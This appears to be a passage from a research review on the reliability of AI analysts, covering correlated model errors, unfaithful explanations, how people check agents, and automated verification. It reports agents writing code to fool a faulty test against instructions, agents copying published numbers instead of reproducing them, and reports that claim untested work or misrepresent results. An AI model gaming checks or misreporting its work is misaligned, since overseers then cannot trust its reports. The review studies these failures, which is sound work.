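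Henning, Ojha and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Trading*, ran this market with 20 copies of one model at a time and compared the results with 19 human markets. The average human price typically differed from 14 by about 21 units (the square root of the mean squared difference), compared with less than 1 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. The AI traders' strategies also varied less than people's. Grok-2 produced a bubble and a crash, and GPT-3.5 produced a bubble without a crash, but even their prices stayed within about 5 units of 14 on the same measure.

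*Dissecting AI Trading* (Ouyang and Sui, 2026) tested 14 models in a similar market and found more human-like behaviour. The AI traders expected recent price rises to continue, even though they had the information to work out that the share was worth 14. They also acted on their forecasts more consistently than surveys suggest human investors do. The size of the bubbles depended heavily on the model. Prices were typically about 11 units away from the share's value with Llama 3.1 70B, but only about 0.2 away with the later Llama 3.3 70B.

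Ouyang and Sui also report that the models showed the disposition effect, a tendency to sell shares that have gained value and keep those that have lost it. This evidence is less convincing because the researchers set the purchase price of the original shares at 14. A trader who had bought no more shares therefore showed a gain only when the price was above 14, which is also when selling makes sense. The researchers controlled for the traders' price forecasts, which reduces this problem but may not remove it.

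The two experiments are compatible, because a trader can expect trends to continue without causing a large bubble, and bubble size varied from model to model in both. But all of these models are now old, and Ouyang and Sui compared their models with published research on people instead of running their own markets with human traders.

### Evidence that changes nothing

Scientific work requires an analyst to revise a belief when a test contradicts it. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* covers more than 25,000 runs by agents using GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the open-weight GPT-OSS-120B. The tasks came from eight scientific areas and included identifying dissolved ions, working out a hidden circuit from resistance measurements and running molecular simulations.

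To study the agents' reasoning, the researchers took a balanced sample of traces and used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to label the steps, for example as a hypothesis, a test or an updated belief. On 25 traces, its labels agreed with those of human experts 95.7% of the time, slightly more often than the experts agreed with one another. The labels showed how common several patterns were:

| Pattern | Share of traces |
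|---|---|
| The agent obtained evidence and went on without using it | 68% |
| The agent never updated a belief | 71% |
| The agent stated a hypothesis without testing it | 53% |
| The agent changed a belief because evidence refuted it | 26% |
| The agent used several independent tests of one hypothesis | 7% |

The 68% figure is the share of traces in which an agent ignored some evidence, not the share of all evidence that agents ignored. Some failures to revise a hypothesis may be harmless, because an agent whose first hypothesis is right has nothing to revise, and some tasks mainly required following a procedure. But even on tasks that centred on testing hypotheses, agents ignored evidence in 60% of traces.

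These figures have no human baseline, because the researchers judged the agents against norms of good scientific reasoning and did not give the same tasks to human scientists. People also hold on to refuted ideas, but it is unknown whether they would do so more or less often than the agents on these tasks. Measuring this would require records of human reasoning as detailed as an agent's trace, which scientists rarely keep.

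Newer agents have a related problem. *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* tested agents that included Claude Opus 5.5. Its tests removed the evidence for an answer or, in some cases, reversed it so that the data supported a different answer. Only 61% of runs followed the reversed evidence. A biologist might reasonably distrust data that contradict established knowledge, but most of the runs that kept the old answer did not mention any conflict. *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause* (2026) likewise found that agents usually come across the evidence that would decide between rival explanations but often fail to act on it.

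Better instructions may help. In *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026), an agent that planned its own work spent 83% of its steps on tests and none on updating beliefs. It completed the whole cycle when a protocol required it to link each hypothesis to a test, evidence and a revised belief. The 25,000-run study gives less reason for optimism about such measures. In its statistical model of task success, the underlying AI model's reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the explained variance and the software around it for 1.5%. These findings could both be right, because an agent can record more revisions without reaching better conclusions.

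### Why copies add less than colleagues

A common response to unreliable analysts is to consult several and average their estimates. How much this helps depends on whether they make the same errors. Suppose that each of n analysts makes an error with variance s², and that the errors of any two have correlation r. The variance of the sum of the errors consists of n variances, each s², and n(n − 1) covariances, each rs². Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average:

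[ns² + n(n − 1)rs²] / n² = s²[1 + (n − 1)r] / n

If 20 analysts make independent errors (r = 0), the variance of their average is 5% of a single estimate's variance. If the correlation between their errors is r = 0.5, it is (1 + 19 × 0.5) / 20 = 52.5%, about the same as for two independent analysts. Adding more analysts hardly helps, because the variance of the average can never fall below r times a single estimate's variance, which is 50% of it in this case.

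Each analyst's error can be divided into a part that all the analysts share and a part that is unique to that analyst. Averaging cancels the unique parts and leaves the shared part. Copies of one model have the same training and tendencies, so the shared part is likely to be large. The agent in the eye study made the same coding mistake in all six runs where it wrote its own plan. Twenty people who trained in different places also share some errors, but probably fewer.

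Shared errors also make a result look more certain than it is, because the spread among analysts reflects only the errors they don't share. With r = 0.5 and 20 analysts, calculating the variance of the average from that spread would give 0.025s² instead of the correct 0.525s². The reported standard error would be about 4.6 times too small.

The value of 0.5 is only an illustration, and r will depend on the model and the task. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) measured r for forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 yes-or-no questions. Although the models came from three different companies, their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. With that correlation, averaging the three forecasts leaves 85% of the error variance of a single forecast, compared with 33% if the errors were independent.

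For comparison, Spiro cites earlier research that found correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. The actual gap may be smaller. An unexpected event makes almost every forecaster wrong in the same direction, so any group answering these questions would show some correlation. Spiro did not measure that correlation for individual people on the same questions.

Spiro also compared the topics on which models and human forecasters were too optimistic or pessimistic. Before the release of ChatGPT, the two patterns were closely correlated (0.87), which fits the idea that models inherited human biases. But the comparison used only five topics, and the resemblance disappeared in later questions.

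Choosing more accurate models does not necessarily make their errors more independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models are both wrong, they often give the same answer, and that this is more common among more accurate models. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a multiple-choice question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but the correct answer was often outvoted.

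A group can still be useful if its members make different mistakes. Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, combined 15 models' forecasts of 94 events that happened after the models' training ended. Douven scored the forecasts by the mean squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, so lower is better. A simple average scored 0.313, worse than the 0.25 for always answering 50%. A weighting learned from earlier questions scored 0.241. It tended to give the most weight, positive or negative, to models whose errors differed from the others', regardless of their accuracy. The improvement over always answering 50% was small, but it suggests that a less accurate model can add more to a group than another copy of the best one.

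### Three models that almost always said "buy"

Stock recommendations are an extreme example. *Unanimously Bullish* (Zhang, 2026) recorded daily buy and sell calls by Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek on 24 large US stocks from February to November 2026. When all three made a call on the same stock, they all recommended buying more than 95% of the time, even after the market had fallen.

In 177 such cases, Zhang could check whether the stock rose over roughly the next month. The models' errors had a correlation of 0.96. The formula above then gives the three models the value of

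3 / (1 + 2 × 0.96) = 1.03

independent voters. Each model was right about 60.1% of the time on average. If three such voters erred independently, their majority would be right 64.9% of the time. The actual majority was right 59.9% of the time, so asking three models was no better than asking one.

The near-perfect correlation partly reflects how Zhang selected the cases. DeepSeek recommended selling in 27.5% of all its calls, but the comparison excluded days on which any model made no call. The stocks were also mostly in technology, and many of the one-month periods overlapped. These models might therefore agree less closely on other questions, but the data do show that a unanimous vote is weak evidence when the models nearly always give the same answer.

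### Cheating that spreads

The three models in Zhang's study had no contact with one another. AI analysts that share files or messages can also pick up errors from each other, as the finance agents did when they copied methods from top-rated reports. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments, with six commercial models and about 20,000 agents, that tested whether cheating spreads this way.

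The agents had to solve programming problems in which one faulty test rejected correct code. An agent could pass that test only by writing code to fool it, which the instructions prohibited. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault. In the first experiment, which used OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna, 7% of agents working alone cheated. In teams with a shared record of earlier submissions, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% of those that had seen only honest work.

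Catching cheats did not fully stop them from spreading. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents who then saw the record cheated too. Vaid suggests that an accepted cheat gives other agents permission, but that any visible cheat also shows them a method that works. Warnings were more effective. In networks of 256 agents, 30% of agents cheated when honest agents stayed silent and 12% did when honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test.

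In these networks too, agents were more likely to cheat if they had a cheating neighbour (44%, compared with 2% of the others). But when the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rules.

Models also differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied a cheat, and in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with a faulty test. Nobody has shown that a questionable statistical choice would spread among AI analysts in the same way. If it did, r would rise as the agents worked together. For 20 analysts, raising r from 0.2 to 0.8 would increase the variance of their average from 24% to 81% of a single estimate's variance.

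The table compares AI and human behaviour on each kind of error, and shows where the human figures come from.

| Behaviour | AI compared with people | Source of human comparison | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing between gambles | Similar on about half or more of the questions for large models | Earlier experiments | Bini and colleagues |
| Judging probabilities and samples | More rational for most large models | Earlier experiments | Bini and colleagues |
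| Forecasting several steps ahead | Similar; both overestimate persistence | Earlier experiments | Bini and colleagues |
| Pricing a share of known value | Much closer to the true value | 19 human markets with the same design | Henning and colleagues |
| Expecting price trends to continue | Similar, but AI traders act on their forecasts more consistently | Earlier research | Ouyang and Sui |
| Adopting an expert's false rating | Unknown | None | Hu and Zhao |
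| Ignoring evidence during an investigation | Unknown | None | *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* |
| Making the same forecasting errors as others | Apparently more correlated | Range cited from earlier research | Spiro |
| Copying a teammate's cheat | Unknown; varies greatly by model | None | Vaid |

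## Do explanations and step-by-step logs help people find errors?

AI analysts can make the same errors, so agreement among them cannot replace a person who checks the work. That person usually starts with the AI analyst's explanation or step-by-step log.

An explanation is faithful if it states what actually produced a result. It can also persuade the reader to accept the result or help the reader notice a mistake, but an explanation that does one of these things may fail at the others. In Berthold's anecdote about the photograph, the AI gave a persuasive but unfaithful explanation, since it had actually read the location from the file's metadata. A faithful explanation can also be useless for finding errors. An agent that treats the missing-income code 999,996 as an income could truthfully report that it averaged all ten rows, which would not reveal the mistake. Researchers call it overreliance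 when a reader accepts a wrong output.

### How researchers test faithfulness

Readers can't tell from an explanation alone whether it is faithful, so researchers change the input or the reasoning and see whether the answer changes. In the best-known test, they add a hint to a question, such as a remark that an expert thinks the answer is B. If the model switches to B but the hint doesn't appear in its reasoning, the reasoning has left out a cause of the answer. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (Jia and Mu, 2026) cites 2025 work by Chen and colleagues in which reasoning models often acknowledged the hint less than 20% of the time.

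*Position: It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency* (2026) describes a related test, which changes the factors presented as decisive in the reasoning. Suppose an AI agent's log gives missing income data as the reason for dropping a country. A tester could fill in the data and rerun the agent several times. If it keeps dropping the country, the stated reason was probably not the real one.

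Jia and Mu changed the reasoning itself. They took questions that a model had answered correctly, planted an error in one step of its written reasoning, deleted everything after that step and made the model continue. A wrong final answer suggests that the model was relying on the written step. These are the results for Gemma-2-9B-IT, a small Google model:

| Type of question | Normal accuracy | Planted errors that led to a wrong answer |
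|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 86.5% | 3.9% |
| General knowledge | 74.8% | 22.3% |
| Hard reasoning | 57.9% | 40.9% |

The comparison is not quite fair, because the errors planted in the mathematics questions were wrong numbers or operations, while those in the other questions were false statements. Jia and Mu therefore swapped the two types of error. False statements led to a wrong answer in 6.5% of cases on school mathematics, and numerical errors in 64.5% of cases on hard arithmetic, so difficulty seems to matter more than the type of error. Ignoring a planted error is good for accuracy, but then readers can learn little from the written steps about where the answer came from.

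Editing the text may overstate how much a model depends on its reasoning, because the model can reread the altered text and adjust to it. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, replaced the model's internal representation of a step without changing the text. Their puzzles required a model to follow a chain of invented facts. In a small Qwen model, 76.9% of these replacements changed the answer to the one the researchers had predicted, compared with 88.2% of text edits. Both shares are much higher than Jia and Mu's, perhaps because invented facts leave fewer shortcuts to the answer.

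It is also hard to tell from the text which steps mattered. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) restarted a model 50 times from each point in its reasoning. They defined a step's importance as how much it raised the probability of reaching the final answer. In one geometry problem, the model wrote that it might have made an error in the problem setup, and this step had no effect. Later it wrote that the error might be in the coordinates of a particular point, which raised the probability from about 52% to 94%. AI judges that read such reasoning found the important steps more often than a simple baseline, but they missed many.

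These experiments used models with at most 9 billion parameters, far smaller than the ones behind leading AI analysts. The question is also narrower for an AI analyst that runs code, because its script did produce the number and anyone can run it again. But its stated reason for choosing that script over another may be unfaithful. In Gunsilius and colleagues' tests, for example, the agent that tried to restrain its search still favoured significant results.

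### Right-looking results with wrong explanations

An explanation can accurately reflect an agent's reasoning and still be wrong about the world. In *Position: Correct Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, Eulig (2026) asked coding agents to distinguish muons from electrons by the timing of the light these particles produce in a simulated detector. In 4 of 20 attempts by Claude Opus 4.6 and 3 of 8 by two Gemini 2.5 models, the agent's result held up on the data it cited, but the agent justified the result with physics that was inconsistent with its own data.

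Three of the agents measured the share of light that arrived in the first 20% to 25% of each event's duration. This share separated electrons from muons well, averaging 0.92 for electrons and 0.69 for muons at a distance of 10 metres. The agents attributed this to electrons producing a sharper initial burst. However, when Eulig counted only the light in the first nanosecond, the share was 0.37 for muons and 0.17 for electrons, the opposite of what the explanation implied.

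The measure actually worked because electron events contained about eight times as many photons, and a few late arrivals stretched the total duration, so most of the light fell into the first quarter. At 25 metres, where the two kinds of event produce similar amounts of light, both averages were 0.51 and the measure could not distinguish them, although someone who believed the explanation would have expected it to keep working.

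Explanations like these can be useful because they have testable implications. Eulig proposes working out what the agent's explanation implies for a setting that the agent did not use as evidence, then testing that. This check exposed four of the seven faulty explanations. Finding the other three required a calculation with the correct measure, which a reader would have to know already. Eulig designed both checks after classifying the cases, so their success rate on new cases is unknown, and an explanation can pass and still be wrong. Eulig was also the only person who classified the attempts, and the sample is small, so the study shows that the problem occurs but not how common it is.

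### What persuades readers

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested whether explanations help people who cannot easily work out the answer themselves. High-school graduates each judged eight AI answers to problems from a difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. Half the answers were wrong, and participants earned 25 cents for each correct judgement. Each version of the test had 25 participants.

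| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Answer and full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Answer and summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Answer and an argument that it is right | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Answer and arguments for and against it | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning traces make people accept answers whether or not they are correct. Their figures do not support this for the full reasoning, which increased acceptance of right answers and left acceptance of wrong ones unchanged. The arguments for and against look most useful for catching errors, but the drop from 54.2% to 46.9% could be chance, because each percentage comes from about 100 judgements and has a margin of error of roughly 10 points.

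A different model wrote the one-sided arguments after the answer already existed, so they were not a record of how the first model had worked. Participants still found them helpful for understanding how the AI reached its answer in 83% of cases, the highest rate of any explanation. The full reasoning had the lowest rate, at 56.5%. When participants found the full reasoning helpful, they accepted 86.7% of the answers and judged 55.8% correctly. When they did not, they accepted 35.6% and judged 66.7% correctly.

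An AI's reasoning can also persuade people who have information that the AI lacks. In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025), participants had information about personality fit, and the researchers told them that the AI did not have it. Their final decisions matched the AI's 77.3% of the time when they saw no reasoning, 81.3% with brief reasoning and 81.7% with extensive reasoning. More agreement is not always a mistake, but the AI's reasoning could not have accounted for the missing information.

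People notice some errors in AI explanations much more easily than others. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, planted errors in AI explanations of moral judgements and showed one explanation to each of 800 people. Readers noticed 69% of contradictions and 66% of invented details, but only 39% of omissions. They also reported an error in 15.5% of the explanations that had none.

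When a reader sees no problem, the odds of a missing step fall by only 28%, using the earlier formula for a passed check (0.606 / 0.845 = 0.72). The odds of a contradiction fall by 63%. Confident wording reduced the odds that readers reported an error by about 39% compared with neutral wording. Moral judgements differ from data analysis, but an AI analyst's trace can also leave out a step that a competent analyst would have taken.

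### Three studies of people checking an agent

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how people check a web-browsing agent called Magentic-UI. The agent's standard log contains the plan, a description of every action, summaries and screenshots. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company who were familiar with AI agents.

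In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once. One was to calculate how much a family of four would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of daily tickets. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. The most common problem, which occurred in six attempts, was that the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Only three participants noticed, and none of them reached the correct answer. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, although residency can affect the price, and only two participants noticed.

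The other tasks went better, with errors in 1 of 9 attempts to order a pizza and 5 of 10 attempts to compile a list of recipes. In the failed pizza order, the participant read in the log that the agent had added three items to the cart and believed it, but the cart contained two.

In the second study, the researchers replaced the long log with three shorter displays, though participants could still open the original. A flowchart showed the agent's main actions in order. A written summary linked its statements to screenshots. A checklist showed what a correct answer required and what the agent had assumed. Eight of the 12 participants had also taken part in the first study.

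Participants correctly assessed 9 of 23 wrong answers with the flowchart, 12 of 23 with the written summary and 15 of 23 with the checklist, according to counts inferred from the published percentages. The checklist also took the longest, at almost nine minutes per answer. Each display came with different tasks, which may explain some of the difference.

People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process seemed reasonable. One wrote, "I think I could follow a similar process as it did." But an agent can carry out a sensible plan incorrectly. It may misread a page or replace a missing price with a guess, and a summary of the main steps can easily leave out such errors. In Wu and colleagues' eye study, the agent also wrote faulty code from good plans.

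A sensible plan is also weak evidence that an agent's answer is right if agents nearly always produce one. If 20% of answers are wrong, and the plan looks sensible for 95% of right answers and 90% of wrong ones, then 19.1% of the answers with sensible-looking plans are still wrong.

The third study compared the standard log with a redesigned version that added a checklist and linked each item to the relevant text and screenshots. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with each version, and half of the answers were wrong. The researchers reported the differences as Hedges' g, which is the difference between two averages in standard deviations, corrected for small samples. By convention, an effect of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

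For example, participants who correctly identified a wrong answer took an average of 270.8 seconds with the standard log and 229.6 seconds with the redesigned one. The pooled standard deviation was about 61.7 seconds. The figures imply 13 such judgements with each display, for which the small-sample correction is 0.968. So

g = (229.6 − 270.8) / 61.7 × 0.968 = −0.65

| Measure | Standard log | Redesigned display | Hedges' g |
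|---|---|---|---|
| Time to identify a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 |
| Answers judged correctly | 72.9% | 77.1% | 0.18 |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 |

The sample was too small to estimate any of these effects precisely. The 95% confidence interval for the time saving includes zero, the one for accuracy runs from −0.52 to 0.94, and the one for confidence has a lower bound of about zero.

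The small gain in accuracy came from rejecting fewer right answers, not from catching more errors. The published averages and percentages imply that participants identified 13 of the 24 wrong answers (54%) with either log, and that they rejected two right answers with the standard log and none with the redesigned one. People who missed an error were more confident with the redesigned log.

The checklist may have caused some of that confidence. The researchers wrote it by hand from the agent's own account, so it showed a green tick even when the agent had wrongly reported meeting a requirement. Participants could also use the web, and many did the task themselves, which may have hidden a difference between the displays. Several said they would not make that effort in everyday life.

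### Ratings are a poor measure of error-finding

For *How Spatial Biologists Direct and Verify AI-Assisted Analyses* (2026), Hugie, Irger and colleagues observed ten scientists using Claude Science, Anthropic's research tool, on their own data. Spatial biologists study where cells lie in tissue and how they interact. The scientists then rated, on a five-point scale, how much different sources of information had increased their trust. Plain-language explanations averaged 3.90, code 3.62 and checks by an AI reviewer 3.11.

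All ten scientists rated the explanations, but only nine rated the AI reviewer and eight rated the code, so these averages do not come from the same group. Hugie and colleagues did not measure whether any of these sources helped the scientists find errors. All ten said they would not trust a result based on words and code without also seeing an image or plot.

An expert can misread even an image. One participant attributed unusually large cells to the type of tissue, but they appeared because the agent had chosen an unsuitable method for drawing the cell boundaries. In a questionnaire after the session, the same participant named large cells as a reason to doubt a result.

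More explanation is not always better either. In *Agentic Explainable Artificial Intelligence (Agentic XAI) to Explore Better Explanations* (2025), Yamaguchi, Zhou and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 turn a statistical model of rice yields, based on data from 28 fields in Japan, into advice for farmers. The AI revised its advice ten times, each time writing code for more analyses and adding the results. Twelve crop scientists then rated every version from 1 to 7 without knowing the order.

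The average rating rose from 3.68 for the first version to 4.91 after three revisions, then fell to 2.64 after ten. The early revisions replaced vague suggestions with specific ones, such as checking that daily maximum temperatures exceed 25°C for the first 40 days after transplanting. Later versions became long, and the AI had produced 93 figures by the end. These versions also added economic advice, and the crop scientists' ratings for attention to costs rose even though the dataset contained no economic information.

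Fourteen AI models also rated the advice. They scored it higher than the crop scientists did and still preferred the last version to the first, so an agent relying on such ratings might not detect that its explanations had become worse than the original. None of the raters had to find planted errors, and the study did not test whether the advice improved harvests. A specific temperature threshold may be easier to follow than a vague suggestion but no more correct.

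### When explanations do help

Research that predates AI agents found that explanations can cause overreliance on AI. According to Hugie and colleagues, a 2021 study by Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was right. In the same year, Buçinca and colleagues reduced overreliance with designs that made people think more carefully before deciding, but participants liked the most effective designs least.

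More encouragingly, Vasconcelos and colleagues showed in 2023 that explanations can reduce overreliance on AI when checking is worth the effort. An explanation helps if it makes checking the AI's answer much easier than redoing the task.

Suppose that 20% of analyses are wrong and that acting on a wrong one wastes 100 minutes. Redoing an analysis takes 60 minutes and would save 0.20 × 100 = 20 minutes on average, so a busy person will accept the result unchecked. Now suppose that the explanation points to a two-minute check that catches half of the errors. The check saves 0.20 × 0.50 × 100 = 10 minutes on average, so it is worth doing. One such check is the row count that would have exposed the faulty merge Yan and colleagues describe. Spending an hour reading a trace would not be worthwhile, even if it contained the same information.

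Whether an explanation helps also depends on what it contains. Palod and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Kim and colleagues in which explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers, while sources and visible inconsistencies reduced reliance on wrong ones. Readers can check an answer against a source, but an argument for the answer may only persuade them to agree.

The spatial biologists often made such comparisons themselves. One suspected that the agent had removed the background from an image incorrectly, compared the result with the original image and with their own processed version, and found that the agent had done it well. But such comparisons are quick only if the right tools are ready. Another scientist asked the agent for a script to open its results in an image viewer, but the script failed, and it took another 24 minutes to get a working view.

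## What can re-running, source checks and automated review establish?

The spatial biologists checked their agent's work against something other than the agent's explanation, such as the original image. Programs and AI reviewers can make many such comparisons in minutes. What a passed check establishes depends on whether the work was compared with a second run of the code, the output files, the cited papers, a set of tests or a formal statement.

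### Re-running the code

Re-running an analysis tests its computational reproducibility, but doing this by hand is slow. *REPRO-Bench* (2025) cites a project that needed 347 social scientists to reproduce 110 papers. Coding agents can now do much of this work. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* tested Claude Code (with Opus 4.6) and Codex (with GPT-5.3-Codex) on 221 tasks, such as reporting a coefficient to three decimals, drawn from 54 papers. Each agent was given the papers' data and code and ran the full set of tasks three times.

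Claude Code got every task right for 78.0% of the papers. Codex did so for only 35.8%, although it had extra instructions on dealing with broken file paths and missing software. Codex gave no answer to 17.8% of the tasks, and about a quarter of its answers were wrong.

Ten of the tasks lacked the necessary data, so the correct answer was "No Data". The researchers repeated the experiment with the published paper in the folder, then again with both the paper and the prompt described earlier, which nudged the agents toward the published results.

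| What the agent received | Claude Code, all tasks | Claude Code, missing data | Codex, all tasks | Codex, missing data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data and code | 93.4% | 100% | 62.1% | 100% |
| Data, code and paper | 94.5% | 63.3% | 65.4% | 90.0% |
| Data, code, paper and prompt | 94.1% | 70.0% | 74.1% | 60.0% |

When the agents failed the missing-data tasks, they tended to take the expected number from the paper. The researchers attribute both agents' failures to the prompt, but only Codex did clearly worse when the prompt was added, while Claude Code did no worse than with the paper alone. Each missing-data percentage is based on 30 answers, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

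An agent can therefore report a successful reproduction without having reproduced anything. Something similar may have happened on an older benchmark of 28 social science projects. Both agents scored 100% when they could see the papers' titles and authors, but Claude Code fell to 88.9% and Codex to 76.5% when the researchers removed that information. A matching number is good evidence of a re-run only if the agent had no other way to obtain the number.

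The 221 tasks also included no published number that the code contradicted. Apart from the ten tasks with missing data, the researchers kept only results that matched the published ones in three manual runs. The experiment therefore does not show whether the agents would have reported a contradiction between the code and the published number. *REPRO-Bench* did include papers that reproduced badly, and agents had to rate each paper's reproducibility on a four-point scale. The best agent chose the right rating 36.6% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing, but these were 2025 systems.

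Even an honest, exact re-run repeats any mistake in the code, such as treating 999,996 as an income.

### Matching each number to an output

A program can also compare the numbers in a report with the files they supposedly came from. Dong (2026), in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, tested such a check on 74 small scientific programs, each with a run log, a results file and a short report. Dong made these files disagree in 49 cases, and the check caught all 49. In the other 25, Dong wrote the same wrong value, either a thousand times too large or 5% off, into every file. The check caught none of these because the files agreed with each other.

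Re-running the programs did much better, missing only four of the 74 faults, where the output was so close to zero that the change fell within the allowed tolerance. An AI reviewer, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Terra, flagged 23 of the 25 consistent errors, usually by working out the answer from the code. Two of those flags were based on wrong calculations. The method would also be harder to apply to a program too long to work through by hand.

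Real reports contain subtler mismatches. In *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026), nine agents each wrote follow-ups to 15 scientific papers. An AI judge compared the resulting 135 papers with their code and logs, and 114 failed at least one condition of its integrity check. GPT-6 Astra passed on 11 of its 15 papers, while six of the nine agents never passed. GPT-6 Astra was also the judge, so its verdicts on its own papers warrant some caution.

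Most of the unsupported numbers were misattributed rather than fabricated. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) labelled 256 numerical claims from 18 of the papers by hand. About four in five of the unsupported numbers existed in the agent's files but belonged to a different experiment, metric or run. For example, a paper might report an accuracy of 91% for one model when the 91% came from another. A program that only checks whether a number appears somewhere in the files accepts 87% to 95% of these misattributed numbers.

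Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a stricter program that also uses the words around a number to identify its source. Human labellers agreed with 78 of the 85 claims it certified. It certified only about a quarter of the claims it evaluated, but the labellers judged most of the rest to be traceable too. A failure to verify a number is therefore weak evidence that the number is wrong. Results also depend on which model does the grading. When the researchers had a different model regrade 30 of the papers, twice as many passed.

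A number can come from the right run and still not support the conclusion. *From Fluent to Verifiable* describes how The AI Scientist tried to reduce the computation needed to train a neural network without losing accuracy. Its method increased both accuracy and computation, yet the system presented the result in its paper as greater efficiency, citing mainly the accuracy. Tracing the accuracy figures to the logs would not have exposed the problem.

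### Checking that the evidence supports the sentence

Confirming that a cited paper exists is easy, but somebody still has to judge whether it supports the sentence that cites it. The integrity checklist for *FARS* (2026), an automated research system, covers both invented references and real papers cited for claims they do not contain. Alfaqeeh and colleagues cite a 2023 audit of commercial AI search engines by Liu and colleagues, in which citations fully supported only about half of the generated sentences.

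*Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines "claim drift" as an unresolved mismatch between a claim and the sources, code or experiments given to support it. The researchers audited their own research system on three topics and found drift in 3.6% to 16.7% of cases, depending on the topic and the type of evidence. Three competing systems had higher rates in every comparison. Linking claims to evidence while the agent works may therefore help, though the developers ran the test themselves and their own system still showed some drift.

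*From Fluent to Verifiable* proposes a standard for this kind of link, called Auditable Autonomous Research. It has four measures:

- provenance coverage, or how many of the claims link to evidence
- provenance soundness, or whether that evidence really supports them
- contradiction transparency, or whether the report shows conflicting evidence
- audit effort, or how much work it takes to check.

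Ordinary logs list the files an agent opened and the code it ran, but not which result or passage supports each sentence in its report. In one case, an agent planned to test several settings of a validation procedure, then accidentally reduced them to one while fixing a bug. Its report still claimed to cover all of them. The log contained both the plan and the change, but a reader would have had to find them among all the other steps. A link from the claim to the run behind it would have shown the reader that only one setting was tested.

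A report could do well on all four measures and still be wrong if its sources are wrong. For example, many published claims did not hold up in Aczel and colleagues' reanalyses, but a sentence that accurately cites one of them would pass a citation check.

### Passing tests and checking proofs

Software tests run a program on chosen inputs and compare the results with known answers. A pass shows that the program works on those inputs. Dong had Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, write 1,080 short programs, and 1,020 passed the tests the model could see. Dong then ran a larger set of hidden tests, and 110 of those 1,020 programs (about 11%) failed.

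An AI reviewer, GPT-5.6-Terra, caught only 10.7% of the faulty programs in a single reading. Across eight readings combined, it caught 30.0% but also flagged 16.0% of the programs that passed every test. Reviewers from three model families all missed 57 of the 110 faulty programs. Two AI raters later judged that in 44 of these 57, the written instructions did not settle what the program should do. Reviewers cannot reliably find violations of requirements that the instructions omit. For instance, an instruction to remove duplicates from a list may not say whether to preserve the order.

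A machine-checked proof does not depend on chosen inputs. The author writes the theorem and proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a program checks that every step follows from the axioms and earlier steps. If the check succeeds, the formal theorem is true, whether or not anyone understands the argument. Torres (2026), in the newsletter *No. 036*, describes mathematicians who are trying to extract a readable proof from a machine-checked one that nobody yet understands. By contrast, people can follow most AI-written analyses but cannot rely on them.

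The checker does not test whether the formal theorem is the one people needed. Suppose a programmer wants to prove that a sorting program works and writes the requirement as "the output is in ascending order". A program that always returns an empty list meets this requirement, because the programmer forgot to require that the output contain the same items as the input. Torres reports a similar gap in an OpenAI preprint on matrix multiplication, where the Lean version did not match the theorem stated in the text.

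The same gap would remain in a data analysis. A proof that a script returns the exact mean of any ten numbers would hold for the column that contains 999,996, but it would not establish that all ten numbers are incomes.

### Can a scientific claim be tested like software?

Fa and Culjak (2026), in *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, argue that coding agents' success with software does not carry over to empirical science. A coding agent can check each version of a program against its specification and tests, and every failure rules out a wrong version. An agent that analyses a fixed dataset can try many models but has no comparable test of whether its claim is true of the world, so extra attempts mostly produce additional plausible explanations. Only new experiments, controls and replications can rule out large classes of explanation, so Fa and Culjak want people to treat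 an agent's findings as hypotheses until such evidence exists.

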